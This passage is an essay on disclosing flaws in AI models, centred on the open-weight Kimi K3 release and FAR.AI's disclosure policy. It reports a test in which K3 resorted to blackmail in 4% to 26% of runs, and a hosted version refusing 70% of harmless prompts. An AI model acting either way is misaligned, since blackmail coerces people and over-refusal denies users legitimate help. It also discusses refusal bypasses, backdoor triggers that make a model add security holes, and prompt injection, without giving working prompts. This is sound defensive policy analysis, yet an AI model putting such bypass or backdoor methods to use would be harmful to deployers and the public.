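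Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as Ollie Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. It isn't clear whether AISI and CAISI had privately reported their findings to Moonshot, or whether Moonshot changed anything as a result. The assessment doesn't mention a private report, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, which accompanies the weights, has no section on safety and describes no changes since the launch, but a report or changes could have gone undocumented.

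If Moonshot first heard of the findings on July 23, it had four days to respond. The React team fixed its flaw in about that time, but retraining and retesting a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would probably take much longer. Moonshot could have postponed the release, although it could have argued that better hacking models were already available elsewhere. Three months later, it removed hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro, but the timing alone doesn't show that the assessment influenced that decision.

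The interval was also too short, and the access too limited, for thorough testing. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI planned to test K3 the same way as other open models once the weights were public, but by then the results could no longer affect what Moonshot released.

Tests of a hosted model can also give a misleading picture of the published weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's servers with the published weights on another company's servers. The hosted version refused 70% of harmless prompts and 98% of unsafe ones, while the published weights refused 4% and 86.5%. Agarwal attributes the hosted version's refusal rates to a filter that Moonshot applies to prompts before they reach the model and that doesn't come with the weights. The comparison is imperfect because the model's step-by-step reasoning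 was on in the first setup and off in the second. Agarwal invited Moonshot to respond on August 6, ten days after Moonshot published the weights, and had not received a reply when the audit came out on August 10.

An interval would be more useful if independent testers had access to the weights, with Moonshot's filter off. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, the US military academy, reports that CAISI already has agreements with the major AI laboratories to test models before deployment. The agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, whereas the assessment of K3 covered only hacking. The developer should also say where finders can send reports and be willing to postpone the release, because otherwise a serious finding can't change the outcome.

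### Publishing the defence without the attack

Publishing mitigations before technical details works well for flaws that harm the model's holder. A company can limit what its email assistant can do without knowing the exact wording of a prompt injection, just as Rockwell's customers could lock their controllers without knowing how to extract the key.

A public notice that a model's refusals can be bypassed is less useful to people who hold the weights. Every open-weight model has this flaw, so a deployer who needs a filter should already have one. Some deployers who had trusted the model's refusals may still add a filter after reading the notice, but people who want to misuse the model also learn from it that the model is worth trying. The people best able to act on the notice may be ones who don't hold the weights, such as DNA synthesis companies or the makers of software that an attacker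 might target.

Some of these practices can start before an open model becomes dangerous. AISI describes the four to seven months by which open models lag behind closed ones as time to prepare, because defenders who can use the best closed models can find and patch likely targets first. It cautions that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

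Someone who finds a bypass has to withhold more detail than the 2008 pacemaker researchers did, because repeating their attack still took equipment and expertise. If a notice about a bypass leaves out the prompt but explains the trick, a reader can probably reconstruct the prompt. A safer notice identifies the model, the general kind of harm, how many attempts were made, how many succeeded and which defences helped.

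Publishing a defence can also help attackers. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that they could study and detect such articles. When they removed the articles their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Similarly, an attacker who can download a filter can privately test prompts against it until one gets through. Deployers still benefit from public filters, but hosts can keep their own filters private and different from the public ones.

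### Advisories that name a model

An advisory about a controller lists the affected versions so that owners can protect or replace them. If an advisory lists the versions of a model that have weak safeguards, people who want to misuse the model can also use the list to choose which version to download. This adds little risk when anyone can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and deployers need to know which versions to avoid. But if the bypass also works on a hosted model, the advisory shouldn't name that model until its operator has had a short time to fix it.

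Agarwal's results show why the advisory also has to describe the test setup. In one test, K3 resorted to blackmail 4% of the time on Moonshot's servers and 22% to 26% of the time with the published weights. An advisory that gave only one of these figures could mislead a deployer with a different setup.

An advisory about a model also needs regular revision, even though the weights don't change. A flaw becomes more serious if someone finds an easier way to exploit it, or if new software lets the model do more on its own. It becomes less important when attackers move to better models. Each advisory should give the date of the last test, and someone has to be responsible for repeating that test. A model hub or an independent laboratory would be a better choice than the developer, which may have lost interest in an old model or closed down.

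### FAR.AI's rule

Struppek and colleagues describe FAR.AI's disclosure policy in their report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares "unpatched or unpatchable vulnerabilities with the broader community" so that companies, policymakers and researchers can make informed decisions. It followed this policy cautiously for DeepSeek, outlining its attacks but not printing the full prompts.

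Like CERT/CC's deadlines, the rule stops a developer from keeping a flaw secret forever by failing to fix it. How well the rule works depends on the flaw.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular derivative model has a backdoor that makes it add security holes to the code it writes whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. No one can patch the existing copies, so under FAR.AI's rule the researcher would tell the wider community. This is the right decision because almost all the holders are potential victims, and they can protect themselves by using a file hash to identify the file, deleting it, and switching to another model. Delay would mostly help whoever planted the backdoor. Since that may be the uploader, the researcher shouldn't warn the uploader first, even if a patch is possible.

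The researcher should briefly withhold the trigger phrase, since anyone who knows it could use it against companies still running the model. But deployers eventually need the phrase to block it and to test their own derivatives. The researcher could give it to hosts and model hubs on the first day and publish it a week or two later, when most holders who intend to switch have had a chance to. If attackers are already using the phrase, the researcher should publish it immediately.

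**A bypass for biological weapons.** Suppose instead that a researcher finds a prompt that gets an open-weight model to give substantial help with a biological weapon. The rule again favours telling the wider community, but now that community includes the people the researcher is worried about. Defenders also have little use for the prompt, because they already know that people can remove the model's safeguards. They may not know how much the model can help without them, and governments and DNA synthesis companies can use that information without seeing the prompt.

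A group with AI engineers wouldn't need the prompt either, because it could fine-tune the model. The prompt would be most useful to someone with laboratory training who doesn't know how to fine-tune. If the model is very large, this person will probably have to use a hosting company. Moonshot, for example, recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips. A host that has received the prompt in confidence can block it. If the model runs on a laptop, the only protection is that the person doesn't know the prompt. That protection is weak, because they may find another that works, but it is still worth having because the possible harm is so great.

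Whether a flaw can be patched can also depend on where the model runs. FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where DeepSeek could have blocked the old bypass even though nobody can remove the flaw from downloaded copies. For a bypass like this, the finder should send the prompt to the operators of affected hosted models and to companies that host the open weights. Governments should get an assessment of what the model can do. The public needs to know that the model's refusals are unreliable, but does not need to know which open model gives the best help with weapons.

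FAR.AI's rule is therefore a good guide to whether a finder should speak publicly, but a poor guide to how much to reveal.

### Four ways to publish

The table compares the main options, starting from the day the finder is ready to publish.

| Option | Benefit to people who want protection | Benefit to people who want the flaw | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | They can test their systems and build filters immediately | They get a working attack | A backdoor or prompt injection that attackers are already using |
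| Existence and severity only | They can switch models or add general defences, but can't test for the flaw | They learn that the model is worth trying | The public notice about a bypass for a dangerous subject |
| Details to vetted parties | Hosts and large deployers can protect their users | They get nothing unless the details leak | A bypass that hosts and operators can block |
| Delayed details | They get a warning now and a way to test later | They get a working attack later | A backdoor trigger, or a prompt injection that deployers can defend against |

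Full disclosure is easiest to justify when the attack is already circulating, because deployers then need the details more than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a finder may publish a bypass that is still secret because someone else will soon publish it anyway. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise each researcher can use the others as an excuse.

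If the finder publishes only that a flaw exists and how severe it is, outsiders can't check the claim, and the developer can dismiss it. The St. Jude dispute showed how confusing this can be for the people at risk. An independent laboratory can help by repeating the test and publishing its own success rate, which reveals little more than the original notice.

Giving details to vetted parties requires someone to decide who qualifies. The Grover team initially asked researchers to email for access to its larger models, then released them to everyone several months later. Large hosts would easily pass vetting, but a small company running its own model might not hear of it. A coordinator could instead test the company's system and report only whether the attack worked, much as Tenable's scanner identified vulnerable controllers without retrieving their passwords. The attack prompt would still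 appear in the company's logs, so it wouldn't be completely secret.

Vetted researchers may also need permission from several companies. During the audit of K3, Agarwal used OpenAI's models for comparison and to grade some of the answers. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use after standard biology test questions from the audit passed through its systems. Those systems may have been unable to tell the audit from misuse. A researcher who checks a dangerous bypass on behalf of several companies could lose access in the same way.

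A finder who delays publishing the details has to choose a release date without a patch release to go by. For a prompt injection, the finder could publish once the main hosts and application makers have had time to limit what their assistants can do. For a bypass that helps with biological weapons, there is no such date while people can still run the old copies, so the finder may reasonably decide never to publish the prompt.

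A bypass prompt can still be useful if a coordinator or testing centre keeps it and tries it on each new model before release. The bypass that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already been shared on social media, so DeepSeek could have run this test itself. When a bypass is secret, developers depend on someone else to keep it and run the test while the weights can still be changed.
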